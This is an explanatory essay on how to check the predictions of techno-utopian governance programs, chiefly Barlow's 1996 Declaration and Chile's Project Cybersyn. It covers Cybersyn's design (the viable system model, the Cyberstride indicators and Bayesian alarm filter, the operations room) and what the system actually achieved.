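# Earlier techno-utopian governance programs: what they predicted and what happened

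## What these programs claimed and how a claim can be checked

A techno-utopian governance program is a plan or manifesto claiming that a new technology makes possible a much better way of making collective decisions. Such hopes are older than the computer. According to *Cybernetic Utopias*, a teaching text from the University of Southern California, nineteenth-century enthusiasts expected the telegraph, and even the hot air balloon, to bring world peace. The modern form of this hope grew out of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals, machines and organizations, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Wiener's central idea was feedback, as in a thermostat that measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heater on or off. Over the next decades, enthusiasts applied this idea to whole societies, suggesting that a country might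 also use information to correct itself without central control. The personal computer and then the internet seemed to make this possible. *Cybernetic Utopias* finds the same hopes attached to artificial intelligence today.

In seven cases since 1971, advocates made public claims about how people would govern a country, an online service or a shared project together, and enough time has passed to check those claims.

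- Project Cybersyn, 1971 to 1973: Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, and Salvador Allende's government in Chile set out to steer nationalized industry with a telex network and a control room.
- The Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace, 1996: John Perry Barlow, a former rancher, Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told the world's governments that they could not rule the internet.
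- Votes by users, 2000 to 2016: ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, elected part of its board online; Facebook put its policies to a vote; The DAO, an investment fund run by software, let its token holders decide what to fund.
- Free software and open source, from 1983: programmers published code for anyone to use and change, and some of them expected this to move power from companies to users.
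- Wikipedia, from 2001: volunteers wrote an encyclopedia without bosses to assign the work.
- Web 2.0, from about 2004: promoters of blogs, video sites and social networks said that everyone would now have a voice.
- The uprisings of 2009 to 2011: commentators expected Facebook and Twitter to help crowds bring down dictators.

### Five kinds of prediction

Suppose a mayor announces that residents will write the town's budget through a phone app. The announcement contains several predictions, each of which can come true or fail separately. The capability forecast is that the app can take in ten thousand proposals and return one budget that adds up. The adoption forecast is that most residents will use it, not just the few dozen who already come to council meetings. The power forecast is that residents will decide where the money goes, rather than the firm that wrote the app or the officials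 who word the questions. An institution forecast might be that the council's budget committee will close or that a new appeals board will be created. The outcome forecast is that people will end up better off, for example with cleaner streets or fairer taxes.

The structural forecasts are about who will hold power and how an institutional arrangement will behave. A demonstration cannot settle them. A mayor can show an app working in an afternoon, but nobody can know who controls the budget until a few budgets have passed and someone has lost a dispute over one.

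Advocates often combine claims about what a technology can do with claims about what will happen to an institution. *The Past and Future of the Internet* (Boyle 2019) reprints part of a 1994 essay by Barlow on what digital copying would do to copyright. Barlow observed that people could now reproduce a work endlessly and send it around the planet at no cost, which is a claim about capability. He also called copyright and patent law a sinking ship, which is a claim about an institution. The first claim could be true even if copyright and patent law survived.

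In her 2019 essay *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law*, Julie Cohen grants that decentralized ways of producing culture and politics widened access to information around the world. She argues that the larger transformation of government and the economy that advocates had predicted did not follow, and that a handful of dominant global platforms emerged instead. These are privately owned services on which users supply most of the content. On her account, advocates forecast capability and adoption well but structural change badly.

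### Forecasts, promises and rallying cries

A forecaster states what will happen and takes on no duty to bring it about. A promise binds the person who makes it. If a mayor says "your votes will decide" and the council then overrides the vote, the mayor has broken a promise, regardless of what anyone privately expected. A rallying cry is meant to make its hearers act, as when a captain tells a losing team that it is going to win. The captain need not think a win is likely, and the claim is judged by whether the team plays harder.

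Sociologists of technology use "promise" more loosely. Brigitte Nerlich (2017) explains that, in their view, a promise can work even if nobody keeps it, because a picture of the future leads people to invest and organize now, which brings that future closer. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that such expectations matter most before anyone has shown that a technology is useful, when its backers still need to keep it funded. Most of the programs listed above made their boldest claims at that stage.

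Barlow's Declaration is the hard case, because he described it both ways within about a year. In March 2015 he wrote a letter responding to Jacob Silverman's critical article about it in the Washington Post. *Inventing the Future* (Cindy Cohn, 2019) prints the main passage. Barlow wrote that he had known all along that he and his friends were building a total surveillance system, and that he trusted the future Googles no more than the National Security Agency. But he had also taken to heart the computer scientist Alan Kay's remark that the best way to predict the future is to invent it, and he thought it worked in reverse. "So I predicted Utopia, hoping to give Liberty a running start," he wrote. He wanted liberty to get ahead of Moore's law (chips keep getting denser and cheaper) and Metcalfe's law (a network gains value faster than it gains members), which would otherwise deliver what Edward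 Snowden has called "turn-key totalitarianism".

Cohn, a lawyer who worked with Barlow at EFF for decades, accepts that Barlow was inventing a future rather than predicting one. Julie Cohen, who is much more critical of what followed, similarly calls the Declaration deliberate utopianism. If they are right, the Declaration contains few predictions to check.

Barlow's later comments make that reading difficult, because he defended the text as a forecast. In February 2016, for its twentieth anniversary, he reviewed it in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Does Cyberspace Exist* (2016) and concluded, "It holds up." That same week, in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016), he told Andy Greenberg of his thesis that cyberspace is naturally immune to sovereignty, "I believed that was true then, and I believe it's true now." He also admitted that online self-regulation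 had in most ways not developed and that it had been naive to expect the Russian mob to go along with it. The 2015 letter is also hard to reconcile with the 1996 text, which told governments that they had no means of enforcement worth fearing, since someone who already foresaw total surveillance had reason to doubt that claim.

If an author can decide afterwards whether a claim was meant literally or only to raise morale, the claim can never be shown wrong. It is therefore sensible to judge a claim by what a reader could have taken it to assert when it was published, and to consider its effects separately. Barlow's friends give him considerable credit for the effects of his Declaration. Greenberg reports that it became part of an EFF campaign that helped overturn parts of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 American law against indecent material online. Cohn thinks it arguably helped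 persuade the Supreme Court to protect online speech, though she also credits "some strong legal strategy", and it would be hard to show that the outcome depended on the manifesto.

A text written to change the outcome is even harder to score. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined such a prophecy as a false account of a situation that provokes the behavior that makes it true. In his example, a sound bank in 1932 becomes insolvent because enough depositors believe a rumor that it already is and queue to withdraw their money. Astronomers' predictions, by contrast, don't affect the orbit of Halley's comet. Merton also noted that the prophet will cite events as proof of having been right from the start.

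A utopian claim may therefore have come true only because enough people believed it. That would still be some evidence that such programs can work, but weaker evidence of the speaker's foresight. If a hopeful claim failed after many people had acted on it, that is a worse sign than an ordinary failed prediction, because their belief was already helping to make it come true.

A prediction can also fail because people believed it. Merton mentions in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so much that it defeats itself. A critic who warns of surveillance hopes for this result, and a warning that people heeded will look like a bad forecast. The utopians may have defeated their own predictions by accident. According to Julie Cohen, evangelists for openness were so confident that users could protect their own privacy that they treated calls for stricter regulation as attacks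 on the internet's values, and businesses that harvest data grew in the resulting regulatory gap. She does not blame Barlow's followers for the worldwide erosion of rights, but says they helped less than they might have.

### The verdicts

Four verdicts cover the cases.

- Held: the thing happened, in the sense that an ordinary reader of the day would have given the words.
- Held in part: it happened for some people, in some places or for a time, or one half of a double claim came true.
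- Failed: the program ran long enough for the thing to happen, and it did not.
- Not tested: someone stopped the program before the claim could show itself.

The last verdict, "not tested", is easy to misuse, since any disappointed movement can say that nobody ever tried the real thing. It applies to individual claims, not whole programs. The Chilean coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn after less than two years, so a claim about how industry would run itself over a decade was not tested. Engineers could find out within months whether telex machines could carry production figures to Santiago, so that claim gets an ordinary verdict. A program that ends because people lost interest has failed on adoption. For forecasts about power, the way a program ends can itself be evidence. If the company that owns a voting scheme abolishes it, that is pretty good evidence about who held the power.

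Missing dates also make some claims hard to check. In the 1990s *Wired* magazine promised on its cover "25 years of prosperity, freedom, and a better environment for the whole world", which a reader can compare with what happened in those years. Barlow told Greenberg that he had an almost Marxist sense that the shift to a global commons was inevitable, but he gave no year. Because a claim like that can always come true later, any verdict on it is provisional.

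### Where the record misleads

Seven well-known cases can show which kinds of claim went wrong, but not how often techno-utopian programs succeed in general, because the record is biased in both directions. People remember the famous failures. Boing Boing (2016) complained that the Declaration lives on partly as "a straw man for lazy arguments", and Barlow accepted that politicians and executives now used it mostly as a punching bag. Successful forecasts tend to be forgotten because what they described becomes ordinary. Cohn points out that people take it for granted that they can work with someone in Gabon or Bali as easily as with someone across town, which was not obvious in the 1990s. The bias in the other direction comes from obscure programs that ended quietly and left no anniversary articles.

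Vague predictions can also seem more precise in hindsight. Elon University's archive of early internet predictions quotes Barlow saying in 1994 that technology would leap ahead while the law lagged "further behind, more profoundly confused". That wording doesn't specify how far behind, so someone looking back from 2026 could call the prediction right or wrong and find examples for either. The meaning given to a claim can also change over time. "Immune to sovereignty" sounds like a claim that governments cannot reach people online. By 2016 Barlow conceded to Greenberg that a government can intrude, and can imprison or torture anyone it tracks down. He kept the phrase in a weaker sense, that the digital terrain does not favor that sort of control. Where the original words allow both readings, an evaluator should score both and say which one held.

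Critics pick Barlow's boldest sentences. Silverman's article, for example, quotes the opening about the "weary giants of flesh and steel". Checking the claims one by one gives a more mixed picture. Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* went through the document section by section and found that Barlow's circle had foreseen some things clearly and been wildly wrong about others. Barlow's more restrained 1994 essay is easier to check and gets less attention. Boyle lists some of its predictions: encryption would become central to the economy, timeliness and a distinctive voice would count for more, and creative people would have trouble getting paid.

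### The rival prediction

All of these programs faced an objection that predates computers. In 1911 Robert Michels, a sociologist and disillusioned member of the German Social Democratic Party, published what he called the iron law of oligarchy: every large organization, however democratic its aims, comes to be run by a few ("Who says organization, says oligarchy"). In the extracts from his book collected in *Oligarchy*, he argues that the weak need organization to have any power at all. Thousands of members cannot debate every question or settle every dispute, so they appoint delegates. As the work gets more complicated, they stop choosing delegates by lot or rotation and choose people with skills, whom the party then trains. Of the 141 students at the party's Berlin school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got posts in it straight afterwards and 40 went back to manual labor.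 Officials become salaried, permanent and hard to replace, and they come to care more about the organization that pays them than about its original purpose.

Michels asked how, even with better communication, ten thousand people could assemble in one place at a set time as often as party business required. A website removes that obstacle, but it does not obviously answer the rest of his argument, because the main cause he named was the technical need for leaders. Hugo Drochon notes in his 2020 article *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* that Michels also found members skipping committee meetings and preferring to hear their heroes speak, and that he blamed the failure of party referendums on incompetence and lack of time. Since these problems had little to do with distance, how far a given program answers Michels depends on which of the obstacles its technology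 removes.

Michels's iron law of oligarchy is a forecast about who will hold power, and it can be tested only if it is stated so that it could turn out false. Drochon cites the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset's complaint that Michels counted any separation of leaders from followers as the end of democracy, which makes the law true by definition. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014), a study of volunteer-run wikis, gives a testable version with two parts: as a group grows, a small entrenched minority comes to control it, and that minority's interests diverge from the members' and prevail. The second part is weaker. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected as early as 1910 that leaders' interests need not clash with those of the base, and that leaders can be more radical than the people they lead. Michels himself allowed that education and rivalry between would-be leaders could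 hold oligarchy in check. The International Typographical Union, the American printers' union, was a well-known exception to the law, and sociologists in the 1950s judged it the most democratic organization in the country.

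## Project Cybersyn in Chile: the design and what it promised

Michels thought that the members of a large party need leaders because thousands of people cannot settle every question themselves. Stafford Beer had spent two decades on a similar problem, which was that the few people running a steel company or a country cannot settle every question either. He believed cybernetics could tell them how much to leave alone. In 1971 the Chilean government asked him to try this in its nationalized industry.

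### A state sector that outgrew its managers

Salvador Allende, a Socialist, won the Chilean presidency in 1970 by a margin of 1.3 percent of the vote. He meant to bring in socialism while keeping elections, civil liberties and the rule of law, and he gave the job of nationalizing industry to CORFO, the state development corporation. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other private firms. Medina's history of the project, *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), describes how quickly this sector became unmanageable. Workers were seizing factories on their own initiative, sometimes against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list for nationalization. The government put an appointed manager, an "interventor", in charge of each firm. The governing coalition divided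 these posts evenly among its parties, even if a party lacked enough competent people, and some workers refused to listen to managers from other parties. Officials in Santiago meanwhile relied on economic statistics that took six months to collect.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the one closest to the daily running of these factories. As a student he had worked for the Chilean team of SIGMA, Beer's consulting firm, and he later read Beer's books. He wrote to Beer on July 13, 1971. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from a 2011 book, quotes him as saying that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization" to a whole country. Beer had no degree and had made his name applying Wiener's ideas in the British steel industry. He replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance, because "I believe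 your country is really going to do it."

Beer arrived in Santiago in November, for a fee of $500 a day, and on the 12th he explained his plan to Allende through an interpreter. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, easily followed its biological reasoning. He insisted that the system be decentralized, let workers take part and work against bureaucracy. He backed the project on those terms, so it is fair to judge it by them.

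### Variety, and why a ministry runs short of it

Beer measured how hard something is to manage by its variety, the number of distinct states it can be in. A workshop with ten machines, each either running or stopped, has 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible states. With twenty machines it has 1,048,576. Each new machine doubles the number of states, so the total grows much faster than CORFO's staff would if it added one official per machine.

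The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had drawn a general conclusion from this in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. The Cybernetics Society reproduces the version he called picturesque, "only variety can destroy variety," but the exact law is more modest. If any two disturbances lead to different results when a regulator responds to both in the same way, then the number of different results cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of available responses. Under that condition, a manager who faces twelve kinds of breakdown with three possible responses will end up with at least four different results, whatever he chooses, and he needs twelve responses to get the same good result every time.

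The slogan is too strong if it means that a controller must always be as complicated as the thing it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Buffers can reduce variety without anyone making a decision, as when a full storeroom protects a factory from a late delivery. So Beer's argument also depends on Chilean industry in 1971 having more problems than stocks and simple rules could absorb. That was pretty plausible, given the spreading shortages and dozens of newly seized firms.

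A manager who is short of variety, meaning he has too few possible responses to the disturbances he faces, can acquire more responses or arrange for fewer disturbances to reach him. Beer relied mainly on the second method. If each factory handles its own ordinary troubles, the ministry has to respond only to the few that are left. On this view factory independence is a practical necessity, because a ministry that tried to decide everything would run out of responses. That suited a government that wanted to plan the economy without giving orders about everything.

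### The viable system model

Beer based his viable system model on the human nervous system, which regulates digestion without conscious thought and involves the conscious mind only when something hurts. The model describes any organization able to survive in a changing environment and has five levels, which he called systems. Medina shows how the Chilean team mapped these levels onto a state-owned firm and onto CORFO.

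| System | Its job | In a state-owned firm | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the work and runs itself from day to day | Each plant | Each sector committee, such as textiles or steel |
| 2 | Passes figures along and keeps the units from clashing | The information unit | The telex network and data processing |
| 3 | Manages current operations as a whole | The operations manager | General administration |
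| 4 | Studies the outside world and plans ahead | An office for development | The planning office, with the operations room and the simulator |
| 5 | Sets the overall direction | The interventor and the board | The executive vice president |

*Operative communication* (Vehlken, 2022), a study of the project's design, gives the example of System 2 coordinating two workshops that want the same raw materials. Systems 1 to 3 deal with the present and mainly serve Systems 4 and 5 by keeping trivia away from them. System 4 was the novel part, because most Chilean state firms had nobody whose job was to think about the future. Beer found the same gap in most companies of the time.

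The model also repeats at every level, because each System 1 is a complete organization with its own five systems. A plant sits inside a firm, the firm inside a sector, and the sector inside the national economy, and Beer went on to place Chile inside a world of nations. He compared this to the way every cell contains the genetic instructions for the whole organism. The repetition had a practical appeal because, in theory, the same diagram, set of indicators and kind of control room could serve both a shop floor and the presidential palace.

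Applying the model was harder. Raúl Espejo, a senior member of the team, had Beer's manuscript and long sessions with Beer himself, but he recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that many questions remained. Beer's book *Brain of the Firm* (1972) did not explain, for example, whether a firm's finance department was a System 1, or whether quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4. Espejo still considers the model the project's huge contribution, well ahead of the technology. But a model this flexible is hard to test. If competent analysts can draw the same factory in different ways, someone can always say the analyst drew it wrongly when a factory with all five systems fails.

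The top level of the diagram, System 5, raises a more political problem. Beer had explained the levels to Allende from the bottom up and had reserved System 5 for the president. By Beer's account, when he reached it, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, the people." In the version the team drew for CORFO, System 5 is the executive vice president, and there is no box for workers.

### One computer and four hundred idle telex machines

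The team called the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". It had four parts: a telex network (Cybernet), a set of statistical programs (Cyberstride), an economic simulator (CHECO, for "Chilean Economy") and an operations room (Opsroom).

Cybernet was designed around a shortage of computers. In 1968 the three American suppliers had fewer than fifty computers installed in Chile, and the state computing company, ECOM, could give the project time on just one mainframe. Imports were difficult because foreign reserves were shrinking and the United States was restricting credit. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, bought by the previous government in the 1960s and never installed. A telex is a typewriter that sends text over a telephone line, a microwave link or a satellite. Beer proposed that factories send their figures by telex to Santiago,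 where a single computer would process them all. Some factory managers joined because the telex was free.

In his early reports, Beer described controlling the economy in real time, although each firm was to send its figures only once a day. Daily figures were still a large improvement on statistics that took six months. The network was centralized, with every line leading to Santiago. Medina points out that this fitted one side of Allende's politics. Allende had told the French writer Régis Debray that he favored a centralized economy, in which firms would carry out the government's production plans. Cybersyn was supposed to combine central planning with freedom for the factories, mostly through its software.

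### Cyberstride: from tons to ratios

Engineers from CORFO and the state's technology institute visited factories, talked to workers and managers, and drew a flowchart of production. They then chose about five critical variables for each plant, such as energy use, the supply of a raw material, or absenteeism, which they used as a measure of "social unease".

For each variable the team wanted three numbers. Actuality is what the plant achieves today. Capability is what it could achieve today with its existing equipment and people if everything went well. Potentiality is what it could achieve if someone invested in it and removed the obstacles in its way. Cyberstride then worked with three ratios:

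- latency = capability ÷ potentiality
- productivity = actuality ÷ capability
- performance = actuality ÷ potentiality, which equals latency × productivity

In his February 1973 lecture *Fanfare for Effective Freedom*, Beer gives an example with a capability of 800,000 tons and a potential of 1,000,000 tons, so the latency index is 0.8. If actual output were 600,000 tons, a figure added here to complete the example, productivity would be 600,000 ÷ 800,000, or 0.75, and performance would be 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6.

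The ratios have no units, so an official can compare a steelworks with a textile mill without knowing anything about tons or meters. They also distinguish between plants that perform equally badly for different reasons. Another plant might also have a performance of 0.6, but with a latency of 0.6 and a productivity of 1. Its workers are already getting everything possible out of bad equipment, so it needs new machines. The first plant is running at three quarters of what it could do now, and someone needs to find out why.

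### Four readings of one bad day

Cyberstride had to distinguish real changes in a daily index from random movement. If it raised an alarm at every dip, officials would get too many alarms to handle, and if it waited for certainty, the warning would come too late. The team based its solution on a forecasting method that Harrison and Stevens had published in 1971. Conventional forecasts went wrong when a trend changed or a freak value appeared, so Harrison and Stevens included those events in their model and calculated the probability of each whenever a new figure arrived.

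Suppose a plant's productivity index has stayed near 0.75 for weeks and today's figure is 0.60. The drop may be ordinary noise, or a temporary blip caused by something like a power cut. It may be the start of a continuing decline (a new slope). Or it may be a lasting fall to a lower level (a step), as when a machine breaks and nobody can import the part.

This simplified calculation uses invented numbers. The second column gives the probability of each reading before today's figure came in. The third gives the chance of seeing a figure like 0.60 if that reading is correct.

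| Reading | Probability before | Chance of a figure like 0.60 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Passing blip | 6% | 10% | 61% |
| New slope | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Step | 2% | 10% | 20% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two middle columns, divided by the sum of all four products (Bayes' rule). For the blip, 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006, which divided by the total of 0.0099 gives about 61 percent. After one bad day, a blip is the most likely explanation, but the probability of a lasting drop has risen from very low to one in five.

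The next day's figure mostly settles which explanation is right. "No change" and "blip" both imply a return to 0.75, so a second reading of 0.60 makes them unlikely. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of producing that reading, compared with 5 percent for the slope and 50 percent for the step, the probability of a step jumps to about 95 percent. If the index instead returns to 0.75, and the chance of that reading is 50 percent under "no change" and "blip" and 0.1 percent under the slope and the step, the probability of a blip is about 87 percent and nobody needs to act.

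My example leaves out the chance that something new happens on the second day. Any of yesterday's four readings can lead to any of today's four, which makes sixteen combinations. The method merges the sixteen back into four each time, as Kobayashi and Tsuchiya (2002) explain in *ハリソン・スティーブンスモデルの検証*, a Japanese study of it. Without that step, the program would be tracking more than a million possible histories after ten days.

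### Who sees the warning

When an indicator left its acceptable range, Cyberstride issued what Beer called an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The rule about who received the signal was the most original part of the design, and Beer's claims about freedom depend mostly on it.

1. Only the interventor of the affected firm sees the warning.
2. The interventor has a set time to fix the problem in whatever way seems best.
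3. If the indicator has not recovered by then, the Cyberstride team alerts the next level up, the firm's sector committee in CORFO.
4. If the committee cannot fix it either, the warning goes to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting in the operations room, and finally to the executive vice president.

In the design, figures within the acceptable range were not sent to anyone. Beer argued that this left firms in almost complete control of their own operations while still letting outsiders step in when something serious happened.

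In the February 1973 lecture, Beer called freedom a "computable function". In Chile, this meant calculating how long each plant should have to fix a fault before Santiago was alerted. A time limit of zero would send every fault straight to Santiago and leave the manager no independence, while with no limit Santiago would never hear about a failing factory. Beer thought that the right limit for each plant lay in between, that it could be worked out, and that it would give the plant as much autonomy as the whole system could bear. He called setting these limits "designing freedom".

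The engineers set a time limit for each plant, which makes this idea much easier to check than most claims that technology will liberate people. The engineers worked for the state, so a manager had as much freedom as they judged the economy could bear, and an official in a hurry could ask them to shorten the limit. The raw figures also reached Santiago before anyone filtered them, so the manager's privacy depended on officials keeping to a rule at a time when the government was struggling to survive.

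### The simulator and the operations room

Cyberstride dealt with the current day and the next few days, while CHECO was meant to inform longer-term choices by simulating, for example, how investment or wage policy would affect inflation some years later. Ron Anderton, an electrical engineer and operations researcher, directed most of the work in England, using DYNAMO, a simulation language from Jay Forrester's group at MIT. A Chilean team under Mario Grandi checked the calculations. Beer wanted CHECO to be "the government's experimental laboratory", where ministers could test a policy on the model before adopting it.

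The operations room is the part of the project people remember. Gui Bonsiepe, a German designer who had taught at the Ulm school of design, led the group that built it, and Beer modeled it on the British war room of the Second World War. Seven chairs stood in a circle facing inwards, with screens around them. One screen showed the viable system model, with moving lines for the flows between its parts and colored levels for capability and actual output. Another listed warnings from lower levels, with a green band for problems being handled at this level, yellow for those a higher level had taken up, and red for those that needed the top level. The armrests had big buttons instead of a keyboard because Beer expected that the men in the chairs would not type, and he wanted to do without "the girl" who would otherwise sit between them and the machine. He also argued that big buttons would make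 the room suitable for committees of workers.

Much of the operations room was less automatic than it looks in photographs. Behind each of the three data screens stood five carousel projectors with eighty slides apiece, 1,200 slides in all, and the designers drew the charts by hand on cardboard and photographed them. Vehlken reasonably sees the push-button links between slides as a kind of hypertext, but hand-drawn slides were a slow way to show current information. Espejo concedes that, as commentators have pointed out, the room had many ways to display information but few ways to send decisions to the people who had to carry them out. The project was founded on feedback, yet it relied on the telephone and telex for that half of the loop.

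### What Beer promised

The promises came in two waves. In the first months Beer mostly promised speed and better management. After a national strike by truck owners in October 1972 he wrote much more about workers and power, when the main parts of the design already existed. Stated so that someone could check them, the claims are these:

- Near real-time control (capability). Figures from factories all over the country would reach Santiago daily, and a warning would reach the right manager in time to act. Beer told Allende that Chile could do this with its few machines even though richer countries thought it impossible. The team's own phrase was "almost real time".
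- The end of the thick report (institution). The government would eventually discard its monthly and yearly printed reports, and officials who knew of a problem could deal with it without going through the bureaucracy. Beer's formula was that "competent information is free to act."
- Freedom as something one can calculate (power). Each plant would have a time limit that left it as much autonomy as possible, and higher levels would respect it.
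- Use by workers as well as ministers (adoption). Workers would sit in the operations room and would draw up the models of their own factories. "There is no-one better qualified to model a plant," Beer wrote, than the man who spends his life working in it. He had begun to prepare training for workers' committees.
- Power devolved (power). "I know that I am making the maximum effort towards the devolution of power," he told his audience in February 1973.

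The last of these is the weakest forecast, since a man can make the maximum effort and still fail. It should be judged by what it led people to expect, which was that decisions about a factory would move towards its workers. Giving a firm autonomy doesn't guarantee that. The warning system protected the interventor, a government appointee, and members of the Communist Party were already complaining that some interventors lived in the old managers' houses and drove their cars.

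The Chilean opposition feared that Cybersyn would be a new form of surveillance, leading to more government control and to abuse. Beer answered the "Big Brother" charge by pointing to the design, which discarded almost all the data and informed the person at the bottom first, whereas a surveillance system would collect everything and report it to the top. He also called his inventions the "people's tools" and said he had designed them with Chilean workers. The argument from design is good as long as officials follow the rule about who sees what. Rod Thomas of Newcastle Business School has defended the government's intentions, using a test from political philosophy to conclude that Allende's leadership was not hostile to freedom or democracy. But the worry about surveillance is mainly about who controls the system next, and General Carlos Prats, the head of the armed forces, saw the operations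 room and took an interest in its military uses.

False data is a separate problem that the statistics only partly address. The Harrison-Stevens filter would probably flag a figure that someone made up in a panic, because it would not fit the previous days' figures, but it cannot detect a lie that is consistent from the start. If the manager of the plant with an output of 600,000 tons and a capability of 800,000 persuades the visiting engineers that it can manage only 700,000, its productivity rises from 0.75 to 0.86 with no increase in output, and the index settles at a healthy level that triggers no alarm. Performance stays at 0.6, so an official who looked at all three ratios could still see a problem, but would blame old machinery. Asking the workers to model the plant, as Beer proposed, would make it harder for a manager to do this alone, but it wouldn't help much if the workers also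 wanted an easy target.

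## Project Cybersyn in practice, with later attempts in Uruguay and the Soviet case

Managers could cheat Cyberstride only if their factories were sending it figures. By September 1973 few factories were doing so, though published counts differ by a factor of five.

### A hundred firms on the network, twenty factories in the software

In May 1973 Allende told Congress that 26.7 percent of the nationalized firms, which brought in half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system. Medina puts that at more than a hundred firms but says they had joined only to some degree. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean half of the programming, told Gómez-Venegas (2023, in *Frictions*) that the system processed data from only about twenty factories.

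The two counts probably measure different things. A firm was on the network once it had a telex machine and reported to Santiago. Before Cyberstride could use a factory's figures, an engineer had to visit, chart the production line and choose the indicators, starting afresh each time, even for two mills in the same trade. The 26.7 percent that admirers quote is best read as the share of firms connected by telex. If a hundred firms made up 26.7 percent of the sector, the sector had about 375, so the twenty factories belonged to at most about 5 percent of its firms.

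Gómez-Venegas also doubts the story of the 400 idle telex machines. He found an inventory from April 1973 that lists 265 teleprinters at the state telecommunications company, 50 of them in storage, and 1,063 at the post office, 182 of them in storage. He concludes that if the team found unused machines, there were fewer than 400, and they were in post office storage. The inventory doesn't establish how many machines were idle in 1971, but a company with 265 machines in 1973 is unlikely to have had 400 to spare two years earlier.

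Another of his corrections matters more for judging the project's politics. In the ideal design, every plant had its own computer and the network linked them all. Chile had 57 computers in 1971, and a mainframe cost between one and two million dollars, so the country could afford only a centralized version, which sent everything to a single machine in Santiago. People in Santiago therefore saw every figure before people at the factory knew what it meant.

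### Warnings that came too late

Once a day someone at the factory filled in a paper form. A secretary probably then typed it into the teleprinter as a string of letters, with three for the industry, five for the firm and the rest for the indicator, such as the stock of polyester. Beer had wanted no typist in the operations room, but the rest of the system depended on one. At the state computing company an operator punched the figures onto cards and fed them to the mainframe. The results went by telex to CORFO, where someone might contact the factory.

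Cybersyn shared its mainframe with other users. On the first machine, an IBM 360/50, its data waited more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy Burroughs 3500. Espejo, who directed the Chilean project, remembers total delays of a few days. Víctor Ganón, who later ran Uruguay's version, writes in the Chilean collection *Cybersyn* that the full cycle could take more than two weeks. Each has a reason to give a figure that favors his own project.

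Even the shorter delay was too long, because Cyberstride also needed a second day's figure to tell a passing blip from a lasting drop. With two days in the queue, a manager whose machine broke on Monday would not hear about it from the system until Thursday, by which time he already knew. Managers understandably forgot to send their data, and Benadof found it very frustrating to keep reminding them.

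Beer's promise of near real-time control therefore held in part. Figures from distant factories reached Santiago within days, whereas the old statistics had taken six months. From late 1972 CORFO wrote a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, which a messenger carried to the presidential palace. The government got no further towards discarding its thick reports. The automatic warnings failed. In his online notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi checked the project part by part against Medina's 2011 book, and he thinks Cyberstride was a complete flop at catching problems early.

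The other two parts did less. The simulator, CHECO, never left the experimental stage. The team tried it on national statistics and blamed the unexpected results on the age of the data. Shalizi found no mention in Medina's book of any decision-maker consulting CHECO. Trouble finding a building and late deliveries from a British supplier delayed the operations room, with its hand-drawn slides, until the end of December 1972. It never went into service. On September 8, 1973, Allende asked the team to move the room to the palace. Medina says his reason is unclear, but Shalizi infers from her book that he wanted to be closer to the center of the telex network.

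### What the telex did in the strike

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners across the country went on strike to protest nationalization and prevent the creation of a parallel state transport body. Their association had 40,000 members, and shopkeepers, professional associations, bank employees and some student and peasant organizations joined the strike. Medina writes that it was meant to halt the economy and create the conditions for a coup.

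Flores opened an emergency command center in CORFO, with twenty telex machines in one room. The government extended the network beyond industry, from Arica in the north to Punta Arenas in the south. By Beer's estimate it carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned from them which roads were open, where the government's trucks were and which places were running short of fuel or raw materials. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate about 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 truckers.

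Cyberstride seems to have played no part in the response to the strike. People read the messages and decided where to send the trucks. Shalizi remarks that telegrams would have done as well, since the main advantage of the telex over the telephone was a written record. The government did not break the strike, which ended in a political compromise. Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet and temporarily appeased the conservatives without fully giving up his program. Popular accounts sometimes say that software broke the strike, which is wrong about both the software and the outcome. The network gave Allende time and a better bargaining position, which mattered a great deal because his government was close to collapse.

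Higher wages and public spending drove Chile's growth of nearly 8 percent in Allende's first year. *Bayesian Socialist Algocracy in 1970s Chile*, a post on the science blog BLOPIG, partly credits Cybersyn for this growth, but Beer first arrived in Santiago in November 1971, the month that year ended.

During a second truckers' strike in August 1973, the government again used the network to track which trucks were available and which roads were open. The information alone was not enough to stop opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that kept running, and by the middle of the month twenty people were dead.

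### The manager who was supposed to hear first

Beer's claim that he could calculate freedom depended on a rule that the manager of a troubled firm would be warned first and given a set time to act before Santiago was told. In practice, according to Medina's book, staff alerted the firm, the central telex room and Espejo, the project director, "all at the same time". She comments that a telex operator could have bypassed this safeguard by walking a short distance to a nearby office. Benadof, however, told Medina that his office processed the figures each afternoon and telexed the results to CORFO without notifying the managers at all.

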